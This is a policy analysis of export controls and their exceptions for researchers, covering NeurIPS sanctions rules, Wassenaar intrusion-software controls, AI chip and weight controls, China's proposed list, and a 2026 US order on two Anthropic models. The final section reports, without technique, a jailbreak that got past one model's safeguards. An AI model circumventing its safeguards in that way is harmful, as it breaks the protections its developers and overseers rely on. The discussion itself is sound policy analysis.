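NeurIPS reversed the policy on March 27, soon after CAST's announcement, as Baptista reported for Reuters. In its apology, NeurIPS (2026) blamed a miscommunication between the foundation and its lawyers and said it had never meant to go beyond its legal obligations. It restored its earlier practice of excluding only people and institutions on OFAC's list of blocked persons.

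Both IEEE and NeurIPS backed down within days, much faster than the banks and suppliers that refused medical trade with Iran. This was partly because the law clearly favored the researchers, but their bargaining power probably mattered too. China had overtaken the United States in papers presented at NeurIPS the year before, according to The Wire China's *The AI Science Separation* (2026), so the conference could not easily do without Chinese authors and reviewers. Iranian patients had no comparable way to put pressure on a Swedish manufacturer.

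The reversal did not undo all the damage. In April CAST was still refusing to count NeurIPS papers, and a former organizer told The Wire China that many of his Chinese colleagues had decided not to submit, for fear of hurting their careers at home. CAST and other national bodies had also begun asking the organizers of Chinese AI conferences how to make those conferences more competitive. Cooperation was already shrinking for other reasons, including visa restrictions. A study cited in the same article found that joint AI research between the two countries peaked in 2019.

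Even the corrected policy may be stricter than the law. NeurIPS's *Institutional Eligibility* says that NeurIPS cannot provide services, including peer review, editing and publishing, to anyone on OFAC's list or anyone it reasonably believes is "affiliated with" a listed person. OFAC's 50 percent ownership test is narrower than this affiliation test. OFAC also accepted in 2004 that peer review and copyediting can fall within the information exemption, although its main counterterrorism regulations leave that exemption out. To apply the law exactly, NeurIPS would have to work out which sanctions program covers each listed institution and what that program allows. Yasser Roudi, an Iranian-born professor at King's College London, suggested to The Transmitter that the organizers could at least tell researchers whether they had asked OFAC for an exemption.

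## How controls on hacking tools made room for security research

Journals and conferences can rely on the exclusion for published work, but security researchers often can't publish what they find. Someone who discovers a flaw in a bank's software usually tells the maker privately, because the details needed to repair the flaw would also help thieves exploit it before it is fixed. Tests of an AI model's dangerous abilities produce the same kind of knowledge, so the controls on hacking tools are the closest precedent for AI safety testing.

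### The 2013 entry on intrusion software

The Wassenaar Arrangement is a group of countries (41 in 2013) that agree on lists of weapons and dual-use goods to control. It cannot bind its members, so each country puts the lists into its own law. After the Arab uprisings of 2011, archives from the fallen governments showed that Western companies had sold those governments surveillance technology. Britain and France responded by proposing controls on "intrusion software", which the group adopted in December 2013 (Hinck, 2018, *Wassenaar Export Controls on Surveillance Tools*).

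The group defines intrusion software as software designed to avoid detection by monitoring tools or to defeat a device's protections. It must also extract or change data, or divert a program from its normal path so that it runs someone else's instructions. The definition covers many exploits, which are pieces of code that take advantage of a flaw.

The entry controlled the tools that generate, operate, deliver or communicate with intrusion software, and the technology for developing it, but not intrusion software itself. A company therefore needed a license to export the console that a police force uses to send an exploit to a dissident's phone, but not to export the exploit. One likely target was Hacking Team, an Italian company whose leaked files listed Ethiopia, Saudi Arabia and Sudan among its customers, according to *Comments to the U.S. Department of Commerce* (Anderson, 2015), a joint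 submission with Human Rights Watch and other groups.

### The American proposal of 2015

In May 2015, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) published its proposed version, *Wassenaar Arrangement 2013 Plenary Agreements Implementation*. It would have required a license for every destination except Canada. The only license exceptions were for certain exports to or for the US government. BIS promised to look favorably on some applications, such as those from American companies supplying their subsidiaries in most countries. By default, it would deny applications for any tool that supported rootkits, which hide an intruder's presence on a device, or zero-day exploits, which use flaws the software's maker does not yet know about. The proposal expressly covered penetration testing products, which companies use to find weak points in their own networks by attacking them.

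BIS received almost 300 comments, many of them hostile. In its published answers, BIS had said that a researcher could send exploit code to a software maker without a license, but that unpublished technology for developing the exploit would be controlled. Sergey Bratus, a security researcher at Dartmouth College, objected that makers need that technical explanation (Bratus 2015). Without it, they tend to issue a patch that blocks the sample code but leaves the underlying flaw in place. The researcher could avoid the license by planning to publish, but that is the worst course when the flaw is in software that runs a power grid.

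Google expected to need thousands of export licenses under the controls, perhaps tens of thousands. Martin and Willis (2015), writing for the company, said the controls could cover its emails, bug-tracking systems and even some in-person conversations. Google had also paid more than $4 million to researchers around the world through its bug bounty program, which rewards outsiders who report flaws. Any technical discussion with one of these researchers abroad might have counted as an export.

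License requirements could delay security testing. Iván Arce, a co-founder of Core Security Technologies whom Bratus quotes, imagined an American company's foreign subsidiary that wants to check 3,000 devices for a newly disclosed flaw. The parent company already owns a suitable testing tool but must get a license before sending it to the subsidiary. Attackers can use the flaw while the company waits for the license.

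Most of this evidence consisted of predictions by people who would have had to comply. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (2015), a digital rights group, described an actual case. The ethics board at Grant Wilcox's British university censored his dissertation because it thought the work might fall within the Wassenaar definitions. The foundation believed that the controls did not require this. It called the case one example among many but named no others. As the foundation wrote separately, Britain's version of the controls was narrower than the American proposal and did not affect vulnerability reporting, so even a fairly narrow rule led a university to overcomply.

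Some critics wanted to narrow the controls rather than remove them. The joint submission supported limits on surveillance exports and asked BIS to control technology for intrusion software only when it went to governments or served military or police purposes.

### What changed in 2017

The Commerce Department withdrew the proposal in late July 2015, according to eWeek's *Tech Allies Lobby to Keep U.S. Rule From Fettering Security Research*. Much of the troublesome wording came from the Wassenaar list, so American officials asked the other members to change it. They failed in 2016 but succeeded in December 2017. Security specialists from outside government advised the delegation.

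The members made three changes. They narrowed the entry on tools from anything designed to operate or communicate with intrusion software to tools for its "command and control", while still covering tools that generate or deliver it. Bratus had warned that the old wording caught malware sandboxes, the sealed environments in which defenders run captured malicious code to study it. The members also excluded software that only delivers authorized updates. Finally, they excluded technology exchanged for either of two purposes, which the Federal Register's *Information Security Controls* (2021) defines for American law:

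- Vulnerability disclosure is the process of identifying or reporting a vulnerability to people or organizations responsible for fixing it or coordinating the fix, or analyzing it with them, in order to resolve it.
- Cyber incident response is the process of exchanging necessary information about a cybersecurity incident with people or organizations responsible for fixing the problem or coordinating that work.

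Both definitions depend on who receives the information and why. The sender needs no credentials, so a teenager who stumbles on a flaw has the same protection as a security company. But if one researcher shares an attack technique with another and neither is responsible for a fix, the exchange falls outside both definitions.

The members did not rewrite the definition of intrusion software, which Microsoft considered the main problem with the control. Hinck also noted that the new text did not explain how the exclusions applied to specific types of items.

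### License Exception ACE, part by part

BIS adopted the revised controls in October 2021, together with a new license exception called Authorized Cybersecurity Exports (ACE). Both took effect in March 2022, and BIS revised the exception that May. Exporters who use it file no paperwork with BIS.

ACE covers tools that generate, control or deliver intrusion software, the software used to make those tools, and related technology. It also covers surveillance systems that search the internet traffic of a whole city or country for information about individuals. It does not list exploits because the new controls do not cover them, and published software and technology are not subject to the EAR.

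Whether an exporter can use ACE depends mainly on the recipient and the country. BIS sorts countries into groups. Groups E:1 and E:2 contain embargoed countries such as Iran and Cuba. Group D:1 contains countries that raise national security concerns, such as China and Russia. Groups D:2 to D:4 cover concerns about the spread of nuclear, chemical, biological and missile technology, and D:5 contains countries under a US arms embargo. The table is based on the current text, eCFR's *Authorized Cybersecurity Exports (ACE)*.

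| Recipient | Can the exporter use ACE? |
|---|---|
| Anyone in Group E:1 or E:2 | No |
| Government user from Groups D:1 to D:5 | No, with narrow exceptions for police, courts and national incident response teams in a few friendly countries |
| Private user in Group D:1 or D:5 | Only for vulnerability disclosure, incident response, deemed exports or certain favored users |
| Government or private user elsewhere | Yes |

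The favored users are subsidiaries of US companies, banks and other financial firms, insurers, and civilian medical institutions, including those that do medical research. Even in China, they may receive the intrusion tools but not the surveillance systems. In Arce's example, the parent company could now send its testing tool to the subsidiary at once. A favored user does not count as a government user, so a state hospital in Beijing may qualify.

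BIS otherwise defines government users broadly, to include government-operated research institutions, anyone acting on a government's behalf, and utilities and airports in which a state holds at least 25 percent of the voting shares. OFAC's 2004 license for publishing, by contrast, did not count universities and research institutes as part of a government.

Two separate rules protect vulnerability disclosure and incident response. The 2017 exclusion removes technology shared for these purposes from the new controls, even when a government receives it. ACE permits exports of the tools themselves, but in a Group D:1 or D:5 country, only private recipients qualify. An American researcher could therefore explain a flaw to a Chinese government response team under the exclusion, but would need a license to send the team a controlled tool that demonstrates it.

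A knowledge test overrides all these permissions. Exporters cannot use ACE if they know, or have reason to know, that someone will use the item to affect the confidentiality, integrity or availability of information or computer systems without the owner's authorization. This test distinguishes a hired penetration tester from an intruder with the same software. Many testing tools contain encryption and qualify for a different license exception, which initially lacked the test. BIS added it to that exception in May 2022 so that exporters could not avoid the test by building encryption into a tool.

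### Two cases

In the first case, an American researcher finds a flaw in a router made by a private Chinese company and reports it to the company in confidence. She sends exploit code, an explanation of how she built it and a small program that delivers the exploit to a test router. The code is not a controlled cybersecurity item, and the disclosure exclusion covers the explanation. ACE permits the delivery program because a private company is receiving it to fix the flaw. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *EAR 'cyber rule' FAQs* (2022) confirm that she may send an exploit to a foreign maker even if neither side intends to publish it. Under the 2015 proposal, her explanation would have needed a license.

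She would probably still need a license if the company were on the Entity List. Unpublished exploit code remains subject to the EAR, and ACE does not remove the restrictions that come with a listing.

In the second case, from the same BIS document, an American security specialist agrees to train the cyber defenders of a corporate partner in a Group D:1 country, using controlled software and technology. ACE would permit the training if only the partner's own defenders came. But the partner has also invited a few government officials, who may bring technical consultants. BIS counts both as government users, so the specialist needs a license even though the subject is incident response. She could instead ask the partner to withdraw the invitations.

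### What the exception fixed and what it left

ACE addressed most of the specific objections from 2015. Researchers can privately report flaws to those responsible for fixing them, who may include bug bounty organizers, according to BIS. Companies can share tools with their own foreign offices. Foreign students can work with controlled material in an American laboratory unless they come from an embargoed country or act for a Group D government. BIS received only 12 comments on the 2021 rule, compared with almost 300 on the earlier proposal, which suggests that most of the industry found the new rule acceptable.

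Working out whether ACE applies still takes effort. In 2015 the Electronic Frontier Foundation cited BIS's list of 32 questions and answers as proof that the proposal was confusing, and the 2022 list has 34. One company warned that it would have to check researchers and bug bounty hunters for government ties before talking to them, and that this would discourage cross-border cooperation. BIS conceded in the Federal Register (2022) that exporters would sometimes have to make these checks, but kept the rule to stop Group D governments from obtaining tools through intermediaries. Other commenters said the disclosure definitions left out routine sharing among researchers. BIS replied that much of what they described, such as reports on attackers' tactics, was never controlled.

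BIS predicted that the controls would lead to about 170 license applications a year and cost exporters $2,520 in total. It assumed that each application would take half an hour, at $30 an hour. The estimate leaves out the time that lawyers and engineers spend deciding whether they need to apply, which is probably the larger expense. One commenter called it a gross underestimate, but nobody offered BIS a better number.

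There appears to be no public count of how often exporters use ACE. Customs filings have a code for it, but exporters send most software and technology electronically, without a filing. No abuse seems to have become public either, though a false claim of vulnerability disclosure would be hard to detect when nobody has to report the transfer. ACE removed legal obstacles that researchers had identified, but nobody has measured how much research it saved or how many tools reached the wrong people because of it.

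### How far the comparison with AI goes

Reporting a way around an AI model's safeguards to its developer is the closest parallel to reporting a router flaw to its maker. The developer can act on the report, as the router maker can, and an official can check who received it. A rule modeled on ACE could protect such reports whether or not the technique is dangerous, which matters because useful reports often describe dangerous techniques.

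The exception for vulnerability disclosure is a weaker precedent for research that needs the model itself. In vulnerability disclosure, information goes to the organization that made the product. A foreign researcher who wants to study how a model works internally needs the developer to send her the weights, and she is not responsible for fixing the model. BIS says that sharing information for general research does not count as disclosure when the recipient has no part in the repair, and much AI safety research would fail the same test.

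Wassenaar's members also had an easier choice because they could leave exploits uncontrolled and regulate the equipment around them, whereas a control on model weights restricts what researchers study. An exploit also loses much of its value once users install a patch, but a stolen copy of a model's weights keeps working and the developer cannot fix it remotely. Officials therefore have more reason to fear a mistaken release of weights.

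Security researchers also had time to prepare, because more than eight years passed between the Wassenaar entry and the American rule. For most of that period, BIS had no intrusion-software control in force while it worked out the exceptions. AI users may not get such a delay, since cyber defenders were among those who lost access to two Anthropic models after the order of June 2026.

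## Exceptions in controls on chips, computing power and model weights

The controls on AI chips, computing power and model weights use cruder tests than License Exception ACE does, mainly where the buyer is headquartered and how much computing power it wants. A safety laboratory, university or hospital may pass these tests, but usually for reasons unrelated to its work.

BIS measures a chip's computing power by its total processing performance (TPP), which is its top speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works with. Nvidia's H100, a common AI chip, performs about 989 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is about 15,800. BIS's tightest control on chips starts at a TPP of 4,800, or at 1,600 for chips with high performance relative to their area.

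### The AI Diffusion Rule

The Biden administration published the AI Diffusion Rule, formally BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), in its last week in office. The rule would have required a license to send advanced chips anywhere in the world, and it added a new control on model weights. Exporters had until May 15, 2025 to comply with most of it. The Trump administration abandoned the rule that month, amid protests from industry and American allies, according to Morrison Foerster. The rule's exceptions were therefore never tested in practice, but they are more detailed than any BIS has written for AI since.

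The control on weights applied to closed-weight models, whose developers keep the weights private, trained with 10^26 or more operations. BIS used the amount of computation as a stand-in for a model's abilities because the two tend to rise together. It would presume that license applications for most of the world should be denied. It reasoned that a terrorist group that obtained an advanced model's weights even once could copy them and use the model indefinitely.

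BIS left open-weight models out of the control, partly because small, independent groups use them to study model safety and defenses against AI risks. A group could also train an open model further, by at least 2 × 10^25 operations, without bringing it under the control. BIS also excluded closed models that were less capable than the best open one, because nobody would have a reason to steal them. The control would therefore have covered fewer closed models as open models improved.

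A foreign safety laboratory could therefore have downloaded, altered and studied any open model. But BIS judged that the best open models were less powerful than the best closed ones, so the laboratory could not have obtained the weights of the models that worried BIS most.

A license exception for allies, called Artificial Intelligence Authorization, would have filled that gap for some laboratories. It allowed organizations to receive controlled weights without a license if they had certain security measures in place and were headquartered in the United States or one of 18 other places, including Britain, Canada, France, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan. The UK AI Security Institute would probably have qualified. A university based in Switzerland, which was not listed, could not have used the exception even for a laboratory in Paris, because it excluded organizations whose headquarters or ultimate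 parent was outside the listed places. Developers could still refuse to share their weights with organizations that qualified.

BIS also waived the deemed-export requirement for people who work for an organization based in the United States or one of the 18 places. A Chinese doctoral student employed by an American university as a research assistant could probably have opened a controlled model's files without a license, while a classmate the university did not employ might have needed one.

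The rule placed no new restriction on using a model over the internet, so a hospital in Kenya could have kept using an American model that ran on the developer's servers. Sending the hospital its own copy, so that patients' records never left the building, would have required a license, and BIS would have reviewed the application with a presumption of denial.

### The exception for small chip orders

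Most research groups outside the allied countries would have bought their chips under another license exception, Low Processing Performance. It let each buyer receive up to 26.9 million TPP, or about 1,700 H100s, per calendar year without a license. The White House's *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) said the overwhelming majority of chip orders were this small, especially those from universities, medical institutions and research organizations.

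Larger buyers faced other limits.

| Route | Limit in TPP | Approximate number of H100s |
|---|---|---|
| Small orders, for each buyer in a year | 26.9 million | 1,700 |
| Ordinary licenses, for each country from 2025 to 2027 | 790 million | 50,000 |
| A data center company that BIS has approved, in one country by 2027 | 5,064 million | 320,000 |

Small orders did not count toward the country's limit, so a hospital would not have had to compete with cloud companies for a share of it.

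The limit allowed a lot of research. A laboratory that bought 1,700 H100s and ran them day and night at 40 percent of their top speed would need more than four and a half years to perform 10^26 operations, the point at which the control on weights began. If it bought another 1,700 every January, it would need a little over two and a half years.

A smuggler can get around a per-buyer limit by creating more buyers. Thirty shell companies could have acquired 51,000 H100s in one year, more than the rule allowed a whole country to import under ordinary licenses in three years. BIS cited reports of a similar tactic, in which Chinese companies had used foreign subsidiaries to buy controlled chips.

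BIS therefore added conditions. Buyers could not have their headquarters or ultimate parent in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo. The buyer had to certify that the order would not take it over the limit, and the seller had to send the certificate to BIS within 30 days of the export. The seller also had to notify BIS of shipments above 3.2 million TPP, or about 200 H100s. These records would have helped BIS notice an unknown company with a large order. But the certificate came from the buyer, who would have had the most reason to lie, and BIS might have received it only after the chips had left.

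The exception also excluded sales through distributors. This would have made diversion harder but would have inconvenienced some of the buyers the exception was meant for. A hospital that normally buys servers from a local reseller would have had to find an exporter willing to sell to it directly.

A lower limit might have been a better defense against smuggling. If each buyer could have received only 200 H100s a year, a smuggler would have needed 250 shell companies to collect 50,000 in a year, and most university laboratories would probably still have had enough. The government never enforced the rule, so there is no record of how much smuggling either limit would have allowed.

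### Chips for Chinese buyers

Direct sales to China became somewhat easier in January 2026, when BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced the presumption of denial with case-by-case review for certain chips going to China and Macau. The change covers Nvidia's H200, the successor to the H100, as well as equivalent and less advanced chips. A Chinese university still needs a license to buy these chips.

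The conditions mostly concern quantity and security. The rule in the Federal Register limits total shipments of a chip to China and Macau to half the number that customers in the United States have received for domestic use. A seller that can easily sell its full quota to large companies has little commercial reason to reserve any chips for a university. The buyer must also screen its users to keep unauthorized people from using the chips remotely, so a university would have to check any visiting scholars who log in to its computers.

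In its *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026), dated May 31, BIS confirmed that exporters still need a license to send advanced chips to Chinese-owned buyers in other countries. Since November 2023, the requirement has covered any organization with its headquarters or ultimate parent in Macau or an arms-embargoed country such as China, wherever the organization itself is. Exporters had asked whether it still applied because the Diffusion Rule moved part of it to a different section of the regulations, and BIS then stopped enforcing that rule. BIS answered a year later, and also referred exporters to its procedure for reporting their own violations.

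The guidance contains no exception for research, medicine or universities. The license requirement depends on where an organization is based and who owns it. A clinic in Dubai that belongs to a Chinese hospital group therefore needs a license for advanced chips, but a British university does not need one just because it employs Chinese scientists.

Until further notice, BIS allows legitimate data center operators that otherwise comply with the regulations to keep using and servicing chips already in place. This would help a hospital whose records already depend on such a data center, but it doesn't entitle the hospital to replacement chips.

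### The rule of November 2026

*U.S. tightens controls on remote access to AI technology amid Nvidia fallout* (McQue, 2026) reported suspicions that Megaspeed International, a data center company in Singapore, was selling Chinese companies remote access to American chips. The November 2026 rule targets this kind of arrangement by requiring a license for data centers that supply Chinese and certain other companies with more than 12 million TPP.

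The license requirement applies only above 12 million TPP, or about 760 H100s, so the threshold works much like an exception for small users. A safety group at a university in Shanghai could rent 100 H100s in Japan, enough to run and study large open-weight models, without having to prove that its research was about safety.

The operator has a harder task because it must track how much computing power it supplies. Morrison Foerster explains that BIS counts data centers together if they are networked to work as one. It is less clear whether the operator must also add up what it supplies to all its Chinese customers. BIS's overview of the rule refers to computing power supplied to "an entity" in one sentence and to "companies" in another. If the combined total counts, a university's 100 chips could push the operator over the threshold, and the operator would probably drop the university before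 a larger customer.

The requirement can also apply after the chips have arrived. If a data center that first served European customers later supplies Chinese ones above the threshold, its owner or operator needs a license for the change. Building the chips into a foreign-made server does not avoid the rule, because BIS's usual allowance for small amounts of American content does not apply.

BIS's summary of the rule includes the exemption for commercial recommender systems. Neither that summary nor Morrison Foerster's list of the main changes includes an exemption for research, medicine or universities. The hypothetical cases below apply the rule as those two sources describe it.

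| Case | Does the rule require a license for the chips? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A university in São Paulo buys eight H100s | Yes | Brazil is one of the five countries that BIS added because of diversion |
| The university rents H100s from an American company's data center in Brazil | No, if the exporter files the required reports | The chips went to a company with a US headquarters |
| A safety group in Shanghai rents 100 H100s in Japan | Not because of this rental alone | 1.6 million TPP is below the threshold |
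| A hospital network in Shanghai rents 1,000 H100s in Japan to read scans | Yes | 15.8 million TPP is above the threshold |
| An online shop in Shanghai rents 1,000 H100s in Japan to recommend products | No | BIS exempts commercial recommender systems |

A shop that uses chips to recommend products is exempt, but a hospital that uses the same number of chips in the same country to read scans is not. BIS considered recommender systems less of a threat, which is arguably also true of software that reads scans. A data center would find it hard to verify that a customer was using its chips only to read scans, but BIS accepted the same difficulty with product recommendations.

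For small buyers in Brazil and the other four added countries, the November rule is stricter than the Diffusion Rule would have been. The university in São Paulo could have bought its eight H100s under the small-order exception, which BIS has now removed along with most of the others. Morrison Foerster notes that one exception remains, for companies that develop, produce or store chips. Under the Diffusion Rule, nobody could use that exception to train AI models, so it is of little use to a laboratory.

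The university can rent computing power from an American company, but on the company's terms. A hospital that must keep patients' records on its own machines cannot rent this way. Buyers in other countries may face the same problem later, because the Secretary of Commerce can add countries to the list after consulting the Secretary of State or the White House. BIS also warned that it might impose new license requirements on countries that tolerate evasion, so universities could lose access to chips because of smuggling in their country.

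Data centers that were already supplying Chinese companies above the threshold have 90 days, until February 17, 2027, to obtain a license if they want to continue. Those that continue without one may face future export restrictions. Applying by that date is not enough, so a slow decision by BIS could force an operator to choose between its customers and its future supply of chips. BIS will review applications case by case, so an operator can explain that a customer is a hospital, for example.

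BIS is accepting comments on the rule until January 19, 2027, so researchers and hospitals can still ask for an exemption. They may have to persuade more than one agency. BIS said in its announcement that the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule and directed BIS to issue it.

### The Remote Access Security Act

The November rule covers remote use only when chips are exported, so it probably does not affect a laboratory in Shanghai that rents chips located in Virginia.

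The Remote Access Security Act, which the House of Representatives passed in January 2026, would go further by amending the Export Control Reform Act so that BIS could require a license for remote access itself. If the bill does not become law before the current Congress ends in early January 2027, its sponsors will have to introduce it again.

The bill would mainly give BIS a power, so exceptions for researchers or hospitals would depend largely on the rules BIS then wrote. Those exceptions would matter more than they do under the November rule, because BIS could require a license for each foreign user's access, even to a few chips, unless it kept a threshold like the present one.

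### China's Announcement No. 48

China is preparing its own controls, with exceptions that differ from the American ones. On October 16, 2026, the Ministry of Commerce (MOFCOM) and the science ministry proposed adding 40 technologies to China's list of prohibited and restricted exports. Twenty-three of them concern AI, including large models, AI agents and computing clusters. The proposal is MOFCOM's *商务部 科技部公告2026年第48号* (2026), known in English as Announcement No. 48. The public could comment on it until November 15.

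The ministries would prohibit exports of 14 of the 40 technologies and require licenses for the other 26. According to Xinhua's *商务部详解修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》* (2026), the prohibited group includes AI that generates and mutates malicious code, while AI-assisted discovery of software vulnerabilities would need a license. Caixin's *中国限制或禁止出口AI、生物医药和光伏三领域共40项技术* (2026) reported that the restrictions also cover models with more than 2 trillion parameters. The number of parameters measures a model's size, whereas the Diffusion Rule's threshold measured the computation used to train it. A smaller model trained for a very long time could therefore fall below the Chinese threshold but have exceeded the American one.

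The prohibitions and license requirements will begin when the ministries adopt the revised list. Until then, exporters of the listed technologies must register before they export, even if the export is already under way. The duty applies when someone transfers ownership of a technology abroad, licenses it for use abroad, or passes control of its owner to a foreign party. MOFCOM can also order registration in other cases. The exporter must identify the recipient and destination, describe the technology and its use, and estimate the export's value. The announcement does not say that the exporter must wait for approval.

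Technology that is already public through open-source release or academic papers would stay outside the controls. A foreign safety laboratory could therefore keep using the Chinese open-weight models it already has. For future open releases, the ministry promises automatic licenses. A spokesperson told Xinhua that these would let developers export practically as soon as they file. The American exclusion for published information protects open release better, because a developer normally files nothing. The Chinese ministry could delay a release without changing the list by taking longer to issue the license.

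The spokesperson also promised automatic licenses for joint research that uses foreign resources and for work on international standards. These would help Chinese researchers who work with laboratories abroad, although the announcement does not mention unpublished manuscripts, which the American rules expressly protect. Members of the World AI Cooperation Organization would get further help with the exports they need for training, sharing technology and writing rules together. Like the Diffusion Rule's exception for allies, this favors researchers from certain countries.

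Security researchers would fare worse, because China does not license exports of prohibited technology. A foreign tester who wanted a Chinese tool for generating malicious code to test defenses could not lawfully obtain it from China. The developer of an AI that finds vulnerabilities could at least apply for an export license. The list may become shorter over time, since the spokesperson said, in answers ifeng published, that the ministries would remove technologies once they were no longer advanced.

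For closed models above the threshold, the license requirement depends largely on where the model runs. If a laboratory in London wanted to study one on its own servers, the Chinese developer would need a license, because running a restricted model locally abroad counts as exporting it. The license could be automatic if the developer installed the model in its own cloud abroad, where it would keep more control. The developer would need no license if the laboratory only sent questions to the model over the internet. The Diffusion Rule would also have left such access unrestricted, unlike the US order of June 2026 on two Anthropic models.

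A foreign hospital could likewise use a restricted Chinese model over the internet, or run a lightweight version on its own devices, without a license. The developer would need a license to provide a full-size copy for the hospital's own servers. The spokesperson promised automatic licenses for restricted technology needed in public health emergencies and humanitarian relief, but was discussing biomedical technology, so the promise may not extend to AI models. Even if it does, routine care would probably not qualify.

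## The June 2026 order on two Anthropic models

The American order of June 2026, unlike the Diffusion Rule and China's proposed list, restricted the use of models over the internet. It made no exceptions for allies, researchers or hospitals.

Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on June 9. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that they share one underlying model but have different safeguards. Fable 5 had strict safeguards, and anyone could use it. Mythos 5 had fewer, so Anthropic gave it only to a few partners in Project Glasswing, its program for companies and agencies that use the model to find and fix software flaws.

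### The letter of June 12

At 5:21 p.m. on Friday, June 12, Anthropic received an is-informed letter from Howard Lutnick, the Secretary of Commerce. Such a letter tells one company that it now needs a license for a specified export. It takes effect at once, and the Commerce Department does not have to publish it or invite comments. The department has used these letters fairly regularly to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular customers in China, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*, but this one applied worldwide.

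The order required Anthropic to get a license before exporting either model to any destination or releasing it to any foreign person anywhere. News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026) quotes the operative sentence, which expressly included deemed exports, so the order also covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's own employees. It had none of the Diffusion Rule's exceptions for such employees or for allied bodies like the UK AI Security Institute (AISI).

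The letter explained how to apply for a license and threatened "prompt criminal and civil penalties" for violations. It covered only the two named models, and Anthropic's other models stayed online. *Early users of Anthropic's Mythos still have access after US order* (Constantin, 2026) reports that some early testers, including Cisco, kept access to a preview version of Mythos.

### Why Americans lost access too

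Within hours, Anthropic shut off both models for every customer, including Americans, whom the order did not cover. The company said it could not reliably verify nationality in real time.

A developer can use internet addresses to estimate where its users are. Blocking foreign addresses would have stopped most use abroad, but a French engineer in Boston on a work visa would still have had access, which the order forbade. Anthropic could have asked users to declare their status, but it would have been liable if they answered falsely, because civil penalties under export law do not require fault.

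If ten million users had declared that they were citizens or permanent residents, and 1 percent of the declarations were false, Anthropic would have given 100,000 foreign persons access. At the maximum civil penalty of $374,474 each, its theoretical liability would have been about $37 billion. BIS would almost certainly have sought far less, but Anthropic had a few hours to decide and had received a letter threatening prosecution.

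The shutdown fits the definition of overcompliance, because Anthropic stopped serving people it could lawfully serve when it could not tell them apart from those it could not. Mölnlycke is still a poor comparison, because it knew its dressings went to a single charity and ruled out even lawful sales. On that first evening, a complete shutdown of Fable 5 was probably the only course certain to be lawful.

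That defense is weaker for Mythos 5. Only a few organizations had it, and Anthropic might have asked the American ones to restrict it to employees who were citizens or permanent residents. Large companies that handle controlled technology often have to know their employees' status already. Anthropic would still have depended on each partner to apply the restriction correctly.

The defense also weakened with time, since a company can build more in two weeks than in an evening. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advised developers and their customers to consider whether they needed controls based on users' nationality. Advance notice would have helped. OFAC gave people 15 days to wind down when it suspended its Iran licenses in August, and BIS gave data centers 90 days under the November rule on chips. Even with notice, checking passports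 for a product with hundreds of millions of users would have been expensive and intrusive, and many lawful users would probably have refused.

### The government's concern and Anthropic's answer

Lutnick's letter referred to a risk that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern would obtain the models, according to Miami Herald's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*. Lutnick sent the letter because researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, had found a jailbreak that worked on Fable 5. A jailbreak is a technique for getting a model to do things its safeguards are meant to block.

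David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, gave the fullest public version of the government's case. In his account, as recounted in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026), a partner trusted by both sides demonstrated the jailbreak, the administration asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and Anthropic refused. Sacks said the jailbreak enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon" and described the export control as a reluctant last resort.

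Anthropic disputed how serious the problem was. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), published the same night, said that the letter gave no details and that officials had offered only verbal evidence. It also said that the jailbreak had revealed a few minor software flaws that were already known, and that other public models could find them without a jailbreak. On June 30 the company added that Fable 5 had in one case also written code showing how to exploit a flaw. Every other model that Anthropic tested on that task could do the same, including its less capable Haiku 4.5.

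If those tests are right, the jailbreak gave attackers nothing they could not already get from other models. Anthropic had an interest in that result, but it also reported that researchers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's own testing body, had examined the old and improved safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong.

The government's better argument was that, after the jailbreak got past one of Fable 5's safeguards, officials could reasonably worry about the others. Fable 5 was essentially Mythos 5 with safeguards added, and Anthropic says Mythos 5 finds and exploits flaws better than all but the most skilled human experts. Anthropic itself thought someone would probably find a universal jailbreak eventually, which would unlock a wide range of harmful behavior, although nobody had found one in thousands of hours of testing before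 the release.

This argument does not explain why the order included Mythos 5, whose users did not need a jailbreak. With that model, the government may have been more worried about who the users were. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026) reported that officials thought some partners were too closely linked to China. The officials reportedly had a South Korean telecommunications company in mind.

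Some observers suspected a political motive for the order. The Pentagon had labeled Anthropic a supply-chain risk earlier in the year, after the company refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, and the two sides were in court over it. The evidence linking this dispute to the order is circumstantial. Only Anthropic received an order, but OpenAI also came under pressure and limited the release of its new model, GPT-5.6, on June 26 at the government's request.

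### Britain and the European Union

The British government spent the weekend after the order asking the White House to restore its access. *Trump rejects UK plea for Anthropic AI ban exemption* (Stan, 2026) reported that a source close to President Trump told The Telegraph there was "zero chance" of an exemption. City AM's *Trump to reject UK plea over Anthropic ban* reported that administration officials indicated they were more likely to relax the order for everyone than for one country. These accounts rest on unnamed sources, but they are consistent with the fact that Britain got no exemption of its own before the US government withdrew the whole control.

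AISI had helped to test Fable 5's safeguards before the release. It was still evaluating the models when it lost access to them, according to The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026). A jailbreak is a failure of safeguards, so the order removed one of the teams best able to check a fix. Rozenshtein makes the same point about Anthropic's foreign employees, some of whom the company might have needed to fix the problem.

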